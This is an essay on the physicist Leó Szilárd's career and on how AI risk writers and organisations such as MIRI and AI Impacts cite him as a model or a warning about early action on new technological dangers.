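# Leó Szilárd as a model and a warning in writing about AI risk

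## Who Szilárd was and why AI risk writers cite him

Leó Szilárd (1898–1964) was a Hungarian-American physicist who conceived the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, helped alert the United States government to the possibility of an atomic bomb in 1939, and campaigned in 1945 against dropping the bomb on Japanese cities. He now appears regularly in research reports, books, essays and forum posts about the danger that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe. The writers who cite him disagree about the lesson of his life. Some present him as a man who saw a danger years before the technology existed and did something useful about it. Others present him as a warning, a frightened scientist who believed that an enemy might be ahead and so helped create the weapon he feared.

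Szilárd's record can support both accounts because some of his actions conflicted with others. In 1939 he urged fellow physicists not to publish their results in journals, but in 1940 he threatened to publish his own. In January 1944 he wrote to Vannevar Bush, who headed the US Office of Scientific Research and Development, about the need for rigid control of the world's uranium. In the letter, which Istvan Hargittai quotes in *Leo Szilard*, he argued that politicians were unlikely to act on this need unless the bomb had first been used in the war and the public had grasped its power. Eighteen months later he was collecting signatures against its use.

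### Chain reactions and fission

Nuclei, the dense cores of atoms, hold large amounts of energy. In the early 1930s physicists could get a little of it out by firing particles at them, but one hit did not set off another, and the beam took far more energy than the hits released. Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the day, dismissed talk of useful power from atoms as "moonshine".

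Szilárd's idea removed the need for the beam. If some element absorbed one neutron (an uncharged particle found in nuclei) and released two, those two could strike two more nuclei and release four, and the process would sustain itself. In such a chain reaction, each neutron that strikes a nucleus releases more than one new neutron on average, so the reaction grows.

In a chain reaction, let k be the average number of new neutrons that go on to strike a nucleus for each neutron in the previous generation. One neutron becomes k neutrons after one generation, k² after two and kⁿ after n. With k = 2, one neutron becomes 1,024 after ten generations and about a million after twenty. After eighty, neutrons have struck a total of about 2.4 million billion billion nuclei, close to the number of atoms in a kilogram of uranium. In a bomb, a generation lasts roughly ten billionths of a second, so all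 eighty take less than a millionth of a second. With k = 0.9, a thousand neutrons dwindle to 900, then 810, and after eighty generations probably none remain.

Whether a chain reaction grows or dies out depends on whether k is above or below one. A reactor holds it at one and gives steady heat, while a bomb needs it well above one. The amount of material matters too, because many neutrons escape from a small lump before they hit a nucleus. The smallest amount that keeps the reaction going is the critical mass.

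In 1933 Szilárd knew of no element that would behave this way. Hargittai writes that he considered beryllium and iodine but lacked the money for a systematic search. In December 1938 the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, working in Berlin, discovered fission, the splitting of a heavy nucleus such as uranium. A uranium nucleus that absorbs a neutron can break into two lighter nuclei and release a great deal of energy. Physicists then had to measure whether fission also releases enough neutrons to keep k above one. The result would give any government strong evidence about whether uranium could be used in a weapon, which is why Szilárd wanted it kept secret.

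### The career in order

Szilárd grew up in Budapest and took his doctorate in Berlin, where he befriended Albert Einstein. He left for England in 1933, after Hitler came to power. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, the idea of a nuclear chain reaction came to him on 12 September of that year as he crossed a London street. The historian Barton Bernstein recounts in *Leo Szilard* (1987) that Szilárd patented the chain reaction in 1934 and assigned the patent to the British Admiralty so that Hitler's scientists would not see it.

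Szilárd moved to the United States in 1938. Early in 1939, teams in Paris and New York, including his own, found that fission releases spare neutrons. By then he had begun pressing physicists and journals to withhold results on chain reactions, because he feared what Germany would do with them. This self-censorship campaign continued through 1940.

The Einstein–Szilárd letter, dated 2 August 1939, told President Franklin Roosevelt that a uranium bomb might be possible. Szilárd drafted it, and Einstein, whose name Roosevelt knew, signed it. Roosevelt responded in October by setting up a small Advisory Committee on Uranium, but money came slowly. According to *The Science & Politics of Leo Szilard*, an essay that relies heavily on William Lanouette's biography, Szilárd drafted another letter for Einstein in the spring of 1940. It warned the White House that Szilárd would publish a paper on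 how to make a chain reaction work in uranium unless the promised funds arrived, which they soon did.

On 2 December 1942 the first nuclear reactor, built of graphite and uranium at the University of Chicago, sustained a chain reaction. Szilárd had designed it with the Italian physicist Enrico Fermi. He later recalled shaking Fermi's hand and telling him the day would go down as "a black day in the history of mankind".

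By then the work belonged to the Manhattan Project, the wartime US Army programme that built the first atomic bombs. General Leslie Groves, who ran it, once wanted to imprison Szilárd as a security risk, and Bernstein reports that the Secretary of War, Henry Stimson, stopped him. Szilárd had justified the bomb to himself as a counter to a German one. Germany's surrender in May 1945 removed that reason, and in July he circulated the Szilárd petition, on the use of the bomb against Japan. About 70 of the project's scientists signed it. *The Science & Politics of Leo Szilard* gives 155, which may include signatures on related petitions at other sites. The United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August and Nagasaki on 9 August.

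He spent his remaining nineteen years on biology and arms control. He took part in the Pugwash conferences, which from 1957 brought Soviet and Western scientists together to discuss nuclear weapons. In October 1960 he met the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, for two hours in New York and proposed a telephone hot line between Moscow and Washington. In 1962 he founded the Council for a Livable World, which raises money for candidates to the US Congress who favour arms control. He died of a heart attack in California on 30 May 1964.

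### Who cites him

AI risk writers argue about a catastrophe that no one has seen, and critics tell them that nobody can usefully prepare for a technology before it exists. Szilárd, a physicist who foresaw the atomic bomb twelve years before it was built, looks like a counterexample, which is part of his appeal to these writers.

In October 2015 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that studies the risks of smarter-than-human AI, published a 72-page case study of Szilárd by the researcher Katja Grace. According to *New report* (2015), the post that announced the study, people already cited Szilárd as someone who had predicted a disruptive technology years ahead and successfully reduced the risk, and MIRI wanted to know whether the story was true and whether it held lessons for AI. For the study, Grace interviewed Alex Wellerstein, a historian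 of nuclear secrecy, in April 2014. *Interview with Alex Wellerstein* describes the conversation as part of a wider MIRI inquiry into early efforts to avert predicted problems. A month after the study came out, Rob Bensinger (2015) posted the announcement, *New report*, on the website of the Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit concerned with AI risk.

AI Impacts, a project that gathers evidence on how advanced AI may develop, lists Szilárd's patent among possible cases of "prescient action". It uses the term for efforts made long before a novel threat arrives, with little established science or feedback to guide them. Its entry on Szilárd draws on Grace's study, so AI Impacts and MIRI both rely on the same investigation. MIRI noted at the time that no one had independently checked the study's conclusions.

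Much of the argument about Szilárd takes place on two public forums. LessWrong, which MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky started in 2009, hosts long posts on reasoning and AI. The Effective Altruism Forum serves effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time, and many of whom rank AI risk among their highest priorities. Neither site requires peer review, though some contributors hold university positions. Academic writers on AI governance, the study of how states, companies and international bodies might steer the technology, tend to have a narrower interest in Szilárd. They want to know what the early bomb programmes suggest about technological races.

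Szilárd's temperament is probably part of his appeal too. Bernstein describes a "one-man lobby" who trusted scientists above politicians and drew up elaborate political schemes that left little room for emotion or national habit. Einstein remarked in 1930 that Szilárd tended to overestimate the role of rational thought in human life. Readers who try to reason about the far future from first principles may find him congenial, and their critics could make the same complaint about them.

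Many of these readers also draw on the same source, Richard Rhodes's *The Making of the Atomic Bomb* (1986), a Pulitzer Prize-winning history in which Szilárd is a central character. The Information's *Visiting Anthropic's Favorite Atomic Author* (2026) describes the book as essential reading at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. The employees' book club ordered 100 copies, and Rhodes travelled to San Francisco in late 2025 to speak to its members. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, counts the book among his favourites. In *Inside Anthropic, the $965 Billion AI Juggernaut* (2026), a Bloomberg interview published in June, he said that he identified with Szilárd rather than J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory that designed the bomb. He also stressed the need for checks and balances on AI.

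The choice is revealing because Amodei, like Szilárd, both builds a technology and warns about it. The Information describes Szilárd as the physicist who conceived the chain reaction and then fought to keep it under human control. That description is accurate but omits August 1939, the episode that matters most to people who read his life as a warning.

Rhodes does not share his new readers' alarm. He told The Information that AI reminded him of earlier moral panics, such as preachers in seventeenth-century England calling coal the "devil's excrement" and protests against the first cars. He thinks societies slowly develop legal, moral and cultural controls for a new technology. The atomic bomb, the subject of his most famous book, fits that pattern rather badly, because the people who feared it in 1939 judged its destructive power roughly correctly.

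### Four readings and two disputed questions

AI risk writers draw four different lessons from Szilárd's life. Some cite him as evidence that people can see a speculative danger early and act on it, since he had the idea of a nuclear chain reaction five years before anyone discovered fission. Writers who worry about dangerous knowledge treat him as a model of scientific secrecy, and they can point to MIRI's finding that his campaign kept many sensitive results out of print. Others use the letter to Roosevelt to argue that a warning can speed up the danger it warns of. Still others treat his petition and arms-control work as the example to follow, rather than his physics or the letter.

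One dispute is whether the United States would have had the bomb as soon if Szilárd had never gone to Einstein. Hargittai writes that Einstein's letter to Roosevelt eventually led to the Manhattan Project. MIRI's summary of Grace's study concludes that the uranium committee, which was set up in response to the letter, does not appear to have caused the later acceleration of the American work. If the letter changed little, the view of Szilárd as a model of foresight loses its best-known success, and the view that his efforts backfired loses most of its case against him.

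The other dispute is whether anything learned from Szilárd carries over to AI. He feared one physical process that depended on one measurable quantity, and within months of the discovery of fission a few laboratories could check whether he was right. AI risk writers have no comparable measurement. Szilárd also dealt with a small circle of physicists and with governments on the edge of war, whereas the leading AI systems come from companies that compete for customers. People who agree on the facts of his career still disagree about how much these differences matter.

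## The view that Szilárd shows early warning can be right

Rutherford made his "moonshine" remark on 11 September 1933, and by Szilárd's account, he thought of a chain reaction the next day. People who cite Szilárd as proof of foresight usually start with this story.

The two events were connected. According to The New York Review of Books, Szilárd objected that even Rutherford could not know what someone else might invent. Szilárd could also consider the neutron, which James Chadwick, Rutherford's colleague at Cambridge, had discovered in 1932. Physicists had mostly split atoms with beams of positively charged particles, which the nucleus repels because it is also positive. It does not repel neutrons, which have no charge. Rutherford was probably judging the prospects of the beams, and he was right about them.

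Rhodes made the scene famous by opening his history of the bomb with Szilárd stepping off a London kerb on a cool, grey morning. Scientific American's *Leo Szilárd, a traffic light and a slice of nuclear history* reprints Rhodes's sentence in which "time cracked open before him". Rhodes notes that Szilárd never mentioned where he was going. The traffic light comes from Szilárd's later recollection, and the exact timing is in dispute.

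### The argument from expert dismissal

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, applied the story to AI in 2014 in a reply to the roboticist Rodney Brooks. Brooks had suggested that a breakthrough today's experts think impossible might be centuries away. Russell answered that it might be only hours away, citing Rutherford and Szilárd. He did not think this proved anything about AI, but he thought the concern needed only a convincing argument that the possibility is more than infinitesimal. He complained that critics kept answering weak arguments, such as the claim that machines will spontaneously become conscious and evil, and ignoring the substantial ones.

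Five years later, Russell criticized the denials themselves in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, an article adapted from his book *Human Compatible*. A group of AI researchers had written in a major report that superhuman robots were probably not possible. Russell found no argument or evidence for this in the report, and answered that nobody can insure against catastrophe "simply by betting against human ingenuity".

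Russell also argued against the milder claim that the danger is real but too distant to matter. If astronomers found a large asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069, he wrote, nobody would wait until 2068 to start work. Waiting is safe only while the time left is longer than the time needed to build a defence, and in Russell's example nobody knows in advance how long the defence will take. Szilárd's case fits this reasoning quite well, since twelve years passed between his idea in 1933 and Hiroshima, and he could not have known at the start how long he had.

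The philosopher Toby Ord puts Rutherford's speech and Szilárd's idea side by side in *The Precipice* (2020), a book about threats to humanity's survival. He concludes, more modestly than the anecdote suggests, that the confident denials of eminent scientists give people reason to doubt a technology, "but not to bet our lives against it" (quoted in Michael Aird, *Failures in technology forecasting*, 2020).

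In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), an essay on AI that could match people across most tasks, Yudkowsky tries to explain why experts go wrong in this way. Nuclear physicists in 1933 split atoms by laborious bombardment, so talk of net energy from atoms may have sounded to them like a claim that the job was easy. On this account, "moonshine" expressed how hard the work felt with the tools of the day, which is poor evidence about the tools of ten years later. Yudkowsky argues that a scientist who cannot see how to do something feels much the same whether it is fifty years away or two. He adds that Fermi was 90 per cent confident in 1939 that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, three years before he ran one himself.

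Yudkowsky tested the point on a panel of well-known AI researchers who agreed that such machines were very far away. He asked them to name the least impressive feat that they were very confident nobody would achieve within two years. After a silence, two of them answered, much more tentatively than they had spoken about the coming decades. He concluded that the confident long-range forecasts did not rest on any model of progress. One panel is weak evidence for that, but the question is worth asking anyone who claims to know what is decades away.

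### Fermi's "ten per cent"

Early in 1939, after news of fission had reached the United States, Szilárd asked the physicist Isidor Rabi what Fermi thought of the danger. Fermi had said "Nuts!", so the two of them went to ask him why. Fermi said there was a remote possibility that uranium gave off neutrons when it split, which might make a chain reaction possible. When Rabi asked what he meant by remote, Fermi said, "Well, ten per cent," and Rabi replied that ten per cent is not remote when you may die of it.

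In *Being Half-Rational About Pascal's Wager is Even Worse* (2013), Yudkowsky rejects the idea that this is a lesson in multiplying small chances by large stakes. The title refers to Blaise Pascal's argument that even a slight chance of an infinite reward justifies belief in God. In such arithmetic, a large enough stake can make up for any drop in probability. A one-in-10,000 chance of a billion deaths has the same expected death toll as a ten per cent chance of a million. Yudkowsky thinks that people who plan their lives around one-in-10,000 chances are almost certain to fail.

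Yudkowsky complains that Fermi's number was too low. As far as he knows, physics gave no reason to think a chain reaction unlikely. The lack of an experiment demonstrating one proved little, because nobody would have expected such an experiment yet even if the reaction was possible. Discovering that it was impossible would have required learning some new physical fact. He suspects that Fermi was putting on a show of solemn doubt and would have said "one per cent" if he had anticipated Rabi's answer. He also refuses to discount Szilárd's judgment for being that of one of the "people who think the fate of the world depends on them", because he thinks a rule of reasoning is bad if it would doom the planet on the one occasion when the danger is real.

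The physics partly supports him. Heavy nuclei contain proportionally more neutrons than medium-sized ones. When a uranium-235 nucleus absorbs a neutron, it has 92 protons and 144 neutrons. It may then split into barium and krypton, whose heaviest stable forms have only 132 neutrons between them, leaving a surplus of twelve. The fragments can reduce this surplus slowly by turning neutrons into protons, but a physicist in early 1939 had good reason to expect that a few neutrons would escape immediately. On average, about 2.5 do so per fission.

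Free neutrons are not enough for a chain reaction. Over 99 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-238, which splits readily only when a fast neutron hits it. Most of the neutrons it releases slow down and are absorbed before they can split another nucleus. Thorium, the other heavy element common in rock, fails for the same reason. Only uranium-235, about seven atoms in every thousand of natural uranium, can keep a chain reaction going. Fermi's ten per cent looks too low as the chance that fission releases neutrons but much more reasonable as the chance of getting all the way to a working chain reaction, and his wording leaves it unclear which he meant.

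Yudkowsky and Nate Soares retell the story in *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They conclude that a person can sometimes tell before everyone else that a technology is possible and that drastic change is coming, but that first intuitions about such changes are a poor guide, even a renowned expert's. Some people have defended Fermi by pointing out that the Earth had never blown up in a nuclear cascade. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that engineers can arrange atoms in ways that nature does not. This is a fair answer to the argument about the Earth, but it doesn't address the problem of uranium-238.

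A larger fault is that Yudkowsky and Soares go from the street crossing in 1933 to Fermi's "Nuts!" in 1939 and leave out the discovery of fission in between. They also describe Fermi as doubting that radioactivity could induce more radioactivity in a chain, but he was talking about neutrons from fission. The radioactivity chain was Szilárd's own idea from 1934, and it does not work.

### What the 1934 patent claimed

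Szilárd set out his idea in a British patent application titled "Improvements in or relating to the Transmutation of Chemical Elements", which he filed in the summer of 1934 and completed in April 1935. He proposed to release nuclear energy through a chain reaction carried by particles with no positive charge and roughly the mass of a proton, or a multiple of that mass. The neutron fits this description, but Szilárd believed that heavier forms of the neutron also existed, and he wrote that the chain reaction needed two kinds of these particles.

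His main example used carbon and beryllium. A carbon-12 nucleus absorbs a double neutron, becomes carbon-13 and releases an ordinary neutron. That neutron strikes a beryllium-9 nucleus, which becomes beryllium-8 and releases a double neutron, and the cycle starts again. Each particle yields one successor, so k is at most one, and any loss makes the chain die out. The two steps together would release about 3.3 million electronvolts, compared with about 200 million for fission. The scheme also requires stable double neutrons, but double neutrons are unstable.

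Szilárd saw that a branching chain would be far more powerful, and he suggested one in which a neutron hits beryllium-9 and two ordinary neutrons come out, making k as high as two. But each step absorbs about 1.7 million electronvolts, so the reaction cannot sustain itself. His defenders point out that the atomic masses published at the time implied that the reaction would release energy, in which case his mistake came from other people's measurements.

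Other parts of his thinking were much better. According to AI Impacts' *Examples of early action on risks* (2016), his amendments of June and July 1934 covered the critical mass, the use of a tamper and the potential for explosives. A tamper is a dense shell around the reacting material that sends escaping neutrons back in. There is a critical mass because a lump of material produces neutrons throughout its volume but loses them through its surface, and doubling its radius multiplies the volume by eight but the surface only by four. A big enough lump therefore keeps enough neutrons to sustain a chain reaction, whatever the underlying reaction is, provided it multiplies neutrons.

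An earlier draft of the patent came even closer to the truth. In March 1934 Szilárd wrote of chains made of ordinary neutrons alone, and named uranium and thorium as elements unstable enough to allow them. The granted patent omits this passage. He had also picked uranium for a poor reason, that it gives off alpha particles, and he did not foresee that it would split. Wellerstein told Grace that Szilárd imagined something closer to artificial radioactivity, in which a neutron makes an atom radioactive and the atom then releases another neutron or two. By Wellerstein's account, when Szilárd looked for money to test elements, he planned to start with iridium, which is fifteen places away from uranium in the periodic table.

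The patent made a sound conditional claim that if some nucleus could support a growing chain reaction and release energy at each step, a large enough mass of it might explode. Szilárd had no evidence that any such nucleus existed. His probability of a bomb was the probability that the right reaction existed, multiplied by the probability that a bomb would work if it did. He understood the second factor better than almost anyone alive, but he was guessing about the first until December 1938, and most of his specific guesses were wrong.

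### Hiding the idea or selling it

In Bernstein's account, Szilárd assigned the patent to the Admiralty to keep it from Hitler's scientists. Wellerstein disagrees. He told Grace that Szilárd did not think a patent would stop the Germans, and was less worried about Germany in 1934 than he was by 1939. Under the Patents and Designs Act of 1907, an inventor could assign a weapons patent to the Crown and have it kept secret, which guaranteed that security officials and technical experts would read the idea closely. In Wellerstein's view, Szilárd hoped they would fund a project to test whether it worked.

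The War Office turned him down. In February 1936 he tried the Admiralty, with a supporting letter from the Oxford physicist Frederick Lindemann, and the Admiralty accepted. AI Impacts quotes Szilárd's covering letter, in which he wrote of bombs "very many thousand times more powerful than ordinary bombs" and warned that foreign powers might use them.

The letter partly supports both accounts. Its warning about foreign powers is a reason for secrecy, but an inventor might also include such a warning to interest a navy. Wellerstein's account of the main purpose is more convincing, because someone who wanted only to hide an idea could have told nobody. Szilárd did want to control what happened to the idea, though. He had separated the chain reaction from his first application so that it could stay out of print, and physicists of his generation had begun to use patents to direct any profits back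 into research.

The patent did little to further either aim. The British authorities kept it secret until 1949 and funded nothing. Wellerstein thinks its only real use was to hold Szilárd's interest, so that he was better prepared than any other physicist when fission was discovered.

### Whether anyone should have listened in 1934

Wellerstein calls Szilárd "half-crank and half-visionary", and wonders to Grace whether a visionary is just a crank who later turns out to be correct. He says the people who thought Szilárd was a crank in 1934 and 1935 were perhaps right. Szilárd was seeking money and attention for a problem nobody could show existed, and no experiment supported his speculations. Wellerstein admits that most historical accounts present Szilárd simply as a visionary and that his own interpretation is stronger than usual, but he doubts serious historians of physics would find it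 very controversial.

One can hardly blame the War Office for failing to infer fission from Szilárd's patent about carbon and beryllium, since even Fermi missed it in his own experiments. By 1935 he had bombarded uranium with slow neutrons and noticed odd radioactive products. He was splitting uranium, but he and almost everyone else failed to realise it for more than three years. Physicists expected a nucleus to lose a proton or a neutron, and did not consider that it might break in two.

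Yudkowsky half concedes the point. He wrote in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* that hindsight makes the past look more predictable than it was, because readers of history know which signs to notice. Of anyone who had correctly said "decades" and later "five years", he remarked, "good luck noticing them amid all the noise". Szilárd was just as hard to pick out in 1934. This is in tension with the earlier essay, where Yudkowsky insists that Szilárd and Rabi saw the logic in advance and that Fermi should have seen it too. The two essays are consistent if it is easier to judge whether something is possible than when it will happen, and if the judgement of possibility dates from 1939, because even that judgement could not be made in 1934.

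This does not mean Szilárd was wrong to pursue the idea. Wellerstein writes that bombarding many elements with neutrons to see what happened was not "a terrible idea", and it would have cost little compared with what was at stake. It could have been reasonable both for a sponsor to refuse and for Szilárd to keep asking.

### The alarmists who were wrong

People remember Szilárd because the bomb worked. Histories mostly leave out people who raised a similar alarm about some other discovery and turned out to be mistaken. Anyone who looks for early warnings that came true will therefore find Szilárd, but can't learn from his case how often such warnings come true.

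Aird makes this objection in detail, although he largely agrees with Ord's and Yudkowsky's conclusions. He notes that the same few cases appear in Ord, Yudkowsky and Russell: Rutherford, Fermi, the surprise of nuclear engineering in general, and the Wright brothers. All of them are less clear-cut than they look. For example, Wilbur Wright's prediction that flight was fifty years away comes from a 1908 speech recalling a remark he made to his brother in 1901. Aird guesses that the writers, or people who influenced them, found these cases because they wanted examples of experts getting things wrong.

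Suppose that experts have made 1,000 confident denials about future technology and that 99 per cent were correct. The ten failures would still be more than enough to supply four anecdotes. If only one per cent had been correct, a writer could pick four from the 990 failures just as easily. A reader therefore cannot tell from the four anecdotes whether such denials are usually right or usually wrong.

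The same reasoning weakens the charge against Fermi. A forecaster who gives ten claims a ten per cent chance each should expect one of them to come true, and Aird suggests that the chain reaction may have been that one. A success does count against a low estimate when the observer picked the case beforehand, because success is five times as likely if the evidence warranted fifty per cent as if it warranted ten. But writers picked Fermi's forecast because the unlikely thing happened, and every case chosen that way is a success, whichever estimate the evidence warranted.

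Readers also select among the ideas in the patent. Szilárd included ordinary, double and quadruple neutrons, linear and branching chains, and several candidate elements. A modern reader knows which of these to focus on. Wellerstein told Grace much the same thing, that the application looks visionary only to people who filter out the parts that were wrong and confused.

Rutherford's denial helped to produce the idea that refuted it, as Ord acknowledges in a footnote. This weakens the story when it is told as a coincidence to show that experts are so unreliable that their denials can fail overnight. Ord also mentions a suggestion that Rutherford privately saw the potential for a weapon and spoke as he did to conceal it. Aird thinks both points weaken the case as evidence about what experts really believe. A reader who replied to him disagreed about the first point, arguing that if a dismissal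 can provoke the discovery it rules out, technology is even harder to predict than Ord and Yudkowsky claimed.

None of these objections changes the fact that a single counterexample, however people came across it, refutes the idea that a leading expert's dismissal settles the matter. Aird accepts this and adds that many people may unknowingly start from something close to that idea. Another reader pointed out that Fermi's private estimate of ten per cent didn't help the public while he was calling the possibility remote, because a listener cannot tell whether "remote" means one in ten or one in a million. This point is sound and probably the most useful in the exchange, since it applies even to experts whose private estimates are excellent.

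The claim does not support any particular warning, however. Reflective Altruism's *Epistemics*, a critique of how some writers argue about catastrophic risk, observes that people can nearly always name another unlikely disaster with enormous stakes. Strong and initially implausible claims therefore need extensive argument before anyone gives them a substantial probability. By that standard, Szilárd's alarm was poorly supported in 1934 and well supported in early 1939, though his fear had not changed. By then he could also run a simple test. On 3 March 1939, he and a colleague used a small apparatus to look for neutrons from splitting uranium, and they found them that evening.

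## What the studies made for AI safety organisations found

A correct warning protects people only if someone responds to it in a way that helps. Between 2013 and 2020, MIRI and AI Impacts looked for people who had usefully prepared for a new kind of danger decades in advance, with little support from other scientists and little chance to learn from mistakes. Szilárd was the closest match they found, although most of what he tried did not work.

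The search began with an objection to MIRI's work from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had asked how anyone should act on worries about unfriendly AI "given our current ignorance about AI". In June 2013 Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, asked Jonah Sinick, who had done research with the charity evaluator GiveWell, to help him make the objection as strong as possible and test it against history. They published their emails in *Can we know what to do about AI?* (Muehlhauser and Sinick, 2013).

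Aaronson's objection was narrower than his question. He thought advanced AI was probably several centuries away, and he told the two men that his view of today's most pressing tasks would almost certainly change if he saw a real chance of it arriving within a few decades. Muehlhauser kept the broader question anyway, asking how anyone can know what to do about AI so far in advance, even if it is fairly likely to arrive later this century. An action aimed at one distant event might have no lasting effect, miss its target or backfire. If most such actions fail, MIRI's mathematical research on safe AI was a poor bet, and improving how institutions make decisions would make more sense because it would help in any crisis.

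### Sinick's quick verdict

Szilárd entered the project through a paragraph that Muehlhauser and his co-author cut from an early draft of a MIRI paper because they had no time to check whether it was fair. The paragraph gave three examples of people who had reasoned usefully about the future from little data. One was Szilárd, who kept his patent from the Nazis. Another was the chemist Svante Arrhenius, who in 1896 estimated how much the Earth would warm if carbon dioxide doubled. The third was Norman Rasmussen, whose 1975 report on reactor safety anticipated details of the accident at Three Mile Island.

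Sinick reported on all three on 22 June 2013, in emails sent within about an hour and a half. He did not think Szilárd had made a difficult prediction. He thought it was "pretty obvious" that a large, concentrated release of energy could destroy things, and just as obvious that a Jewish refugee from the Nazis would not want them to have it. He would have been more impressed if Szilárd had hidden the patent when a Nazi regime was still years away. Muehlhauser saw no need to investigate further, and MIRI's summary of the project listed Szilárd among the cases unlikely to help much in answering its questions.

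Sinick's first point concerns the easier part of the prediction, since the hard part in 1934 was predicting whether any nucleus would support a chain reaction. His second point is better, because Szilárd was responding to a government that already frightened him, whereas MIRI wanted examples of people preparing for something that had not yet appeared.

The emails also give a good reason to distrust quick verdicts. Sinick at first concluded that *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 book on population and resources, had been almost certain to fail, partly because its authors were so young, and he declared that investigation complete. Muehlhauser pressed him to look again. Two weeks later Sinick had read most of the book and reported that both critics and defenders had misrepresented it and that its standards impressed him, but he never went back to Szilárd.

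In July Sinick, posting as JonahS, asked LessWrong readers for more cases in a post also called *Can we know what to do about AI?* (2013). Carl Shulman, another writer on AI risk, replied that many of the cases were known because they had been prescient or influential, so the ratio of successes to failures among them was "almost meaningless". He allowed that systematic differences between the successes and the failures might still be interesting, which is probably the most a list like this can offer. Sinick thought Shulman's criticism too strong and said that he was not simply counting. Another commenter doubted that any of the examples could persuade him to take AI risk seriously, because he thought claims about what would otherwise have happened were too uncertain.

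MIRI published its findings after only a few cases and said that it could not yet draw confident conclusions.

### Berger's criteria

Sinick's list ran from climate science to China's one-child policy, and it was not obvious which entries resembled work on AI. In 2015 Alexander Berger, who worked on grants at the Open Philanthropy Project, a large charitable funder, proposed a set of features to look for. Grace interviewed him that year about early responses to future risks. AI Impacts later defined six features:

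- Novelty: the danger is unlike earlier problems, so people cannot simply adapt an old solution.
- Low scientific concern: credible, well-qualified scientists are mostly not worried.
- Complex prediction: the forecast is complicated, more so than the basic physics of climate change.
- Specificity: the response is useful mainly against this danger. Basic research would fail this test, because people have other reasons to do it.
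- Low feedback: the response is a single attempt, with little chance to see how it is going and correct it.
- Early action: work begins at least fifteen years before people expect the danger to arrive.

Each feature removes something that normally helps people solve problems. Critics had suggested that AI safety work has all of these features, which very few successful efforts have shared. AI Impacts pointed out that such a shortage of successes could have two causes. People may have made many efforts of this kind and failed, which would justify pessimism about AI safety. Or they may hardly ever have tried, in which case the shortage would be almost no evidence about whether such efforts can succeed.

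Grace first examined the Asilomar conference of 1975, where biologists discussed the risks of recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genetic material from different organisms. People often cite it as a case of scientists who saw a technology's dangers early and acted. In June 2015 MIRI published her 67-page study, for which she interviewed the biologists David Baltimore, Paul Berg and George Church as well as Berger. She concluded that the scientists were worried about fairly immediate dangers, which turned out to be effectively nonexistent. The conference seems to have improved laboratory safety and may have averted regulation, but it was a poor model for work on a threat decades away, whereas Szilárd had at least started eleven years early.

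### What Grace concluded about Szilárd

Grace published her study of Szilárd that October. She used several primary and secondary sources and two interviews, one with Wellerstein. MIRI summarised her findings in five conclusions.

The first study credits Szilárd with several successful medium-term predictions. He foresaw a working chain reaction, a bomb thousands of times as powerful as any then in use, and the possibility that such weapons would decide the war with Germany. Counting the last as a success is generous, because Germany surrendered about ten weeks before the United States tested its first bomb. At most, the bomb might have mattered if the war in Europe had lasted longer.

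The second conclusion is that the patent neither kept nuclear technology secret nor won the military's attention, whichever of the two Szilárd intended.

The third conclusion is that his later secrecy efforts did better. He led physicists to withhold many sensitive results and seems to have encouraged others to set up their own restrictions. The effort largely ended when Frédéric Joliot-Curie, a physicist in Paris, declined to hold back a paper on the neutrons that fission releases.

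Grace judged in the fourth conclusion that Szilárd's efforts as a whole probably slowed the German project "in expectation", meaning on average across the ways events might have gone. They may not have made much difference in practice, because the German programme fell far behind the American one for unrelated reasons. The efforts could still have been sensible even if they had little effect.

The fifth conclusion is that the letter alerted Roosevelt, but the committee he set up does not appear to have sped up the later American work.

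The prediction in the story that MIRI set out to check holds up fairly well. The success is more limited, because Szilárd's efforts probably slowed a German programme that was already losing. MIRI wanted to show that such efforts can work, so its willingness to publish this result is some reason to trust the study. There are also reasons for caution. The study was not separately vetted, and Grace's conclusions about the patent and the letter are close to what Wellerstein had told her, so readers who find the same view in both places have not found two independent confirmations of it. Wellerstein also described his interpretations as stronger than most.

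None of the five conclusions mentions AI, but they bear on it through the comparison that Berger's criteria allow. Szilárd's case shows that someone can recognise a strange new danger about a decade ahead and begin work on it, but it provides little evidence that such work achieves its aim. In his report on how the bomb was developed, Ord (2022) cautions that the process depended partly on chance and might not turn out the same way twice. He suggests treating the history as "a detailed account of another traveller's journey in a nearby land" and looking in it for dangers and strategies one might otherwise overlook.

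Grace also asked Wellerstein whether he knew of anyone else who had predicted a problem many years in advance and done something useful about it. He said that at the end of the Second World War many people foresaw "push-button" war with nuclear-tipped rockets, but little came of this except investment in the rockets. People also knew that a hydrogen bomb might be feasible, and some of them set about building it. These examples come from only one historian of nuclear weapons, but they suggest that people who foresee a weapon often respond by trying to get it first.

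### The patent, the secrecy and the letter

In 2016 AI Impacts assessed Szilárd's efforts separately because they differ enough that he can be a better example in one year than in another.

The patent did well against the criteria, and AI Impacts called it "a reasonably good example". Nuclear weapons were a fairly novel threat, and Szilárd probably expected them to arrive abruptly, leaving little time to learn. Other scientists took little interest for at least five years, partly because the physics was so speculative. A secret patent also has little use beyond addressing the threat, though it might encourage domestic research. The weak point was timing, because the bomb came eleven years after the patent and the criteria require fifteen. But the criteria go by when people expected the danger to arrive, and AI Impacts thought it quite plausible that Szilárd had expected it at least fifteen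 years away. The evidence for this is thin, since Wellerstein told Grace he was not sure how concrete a threat Szilárd had in mind.

In the study's assessment, the secrecy campaign of 1939 and 1940 was a closer parallel to AI risk work in one respect, because secrecy mainly slows research abroad and so has few uses beyond the danger in question. The parallel was weaker in another respect, because Szilárd began the campaign later. The letter to Roosevelt came only six years before the bomb, and its purpose was to speed up American research, which has wider uses.

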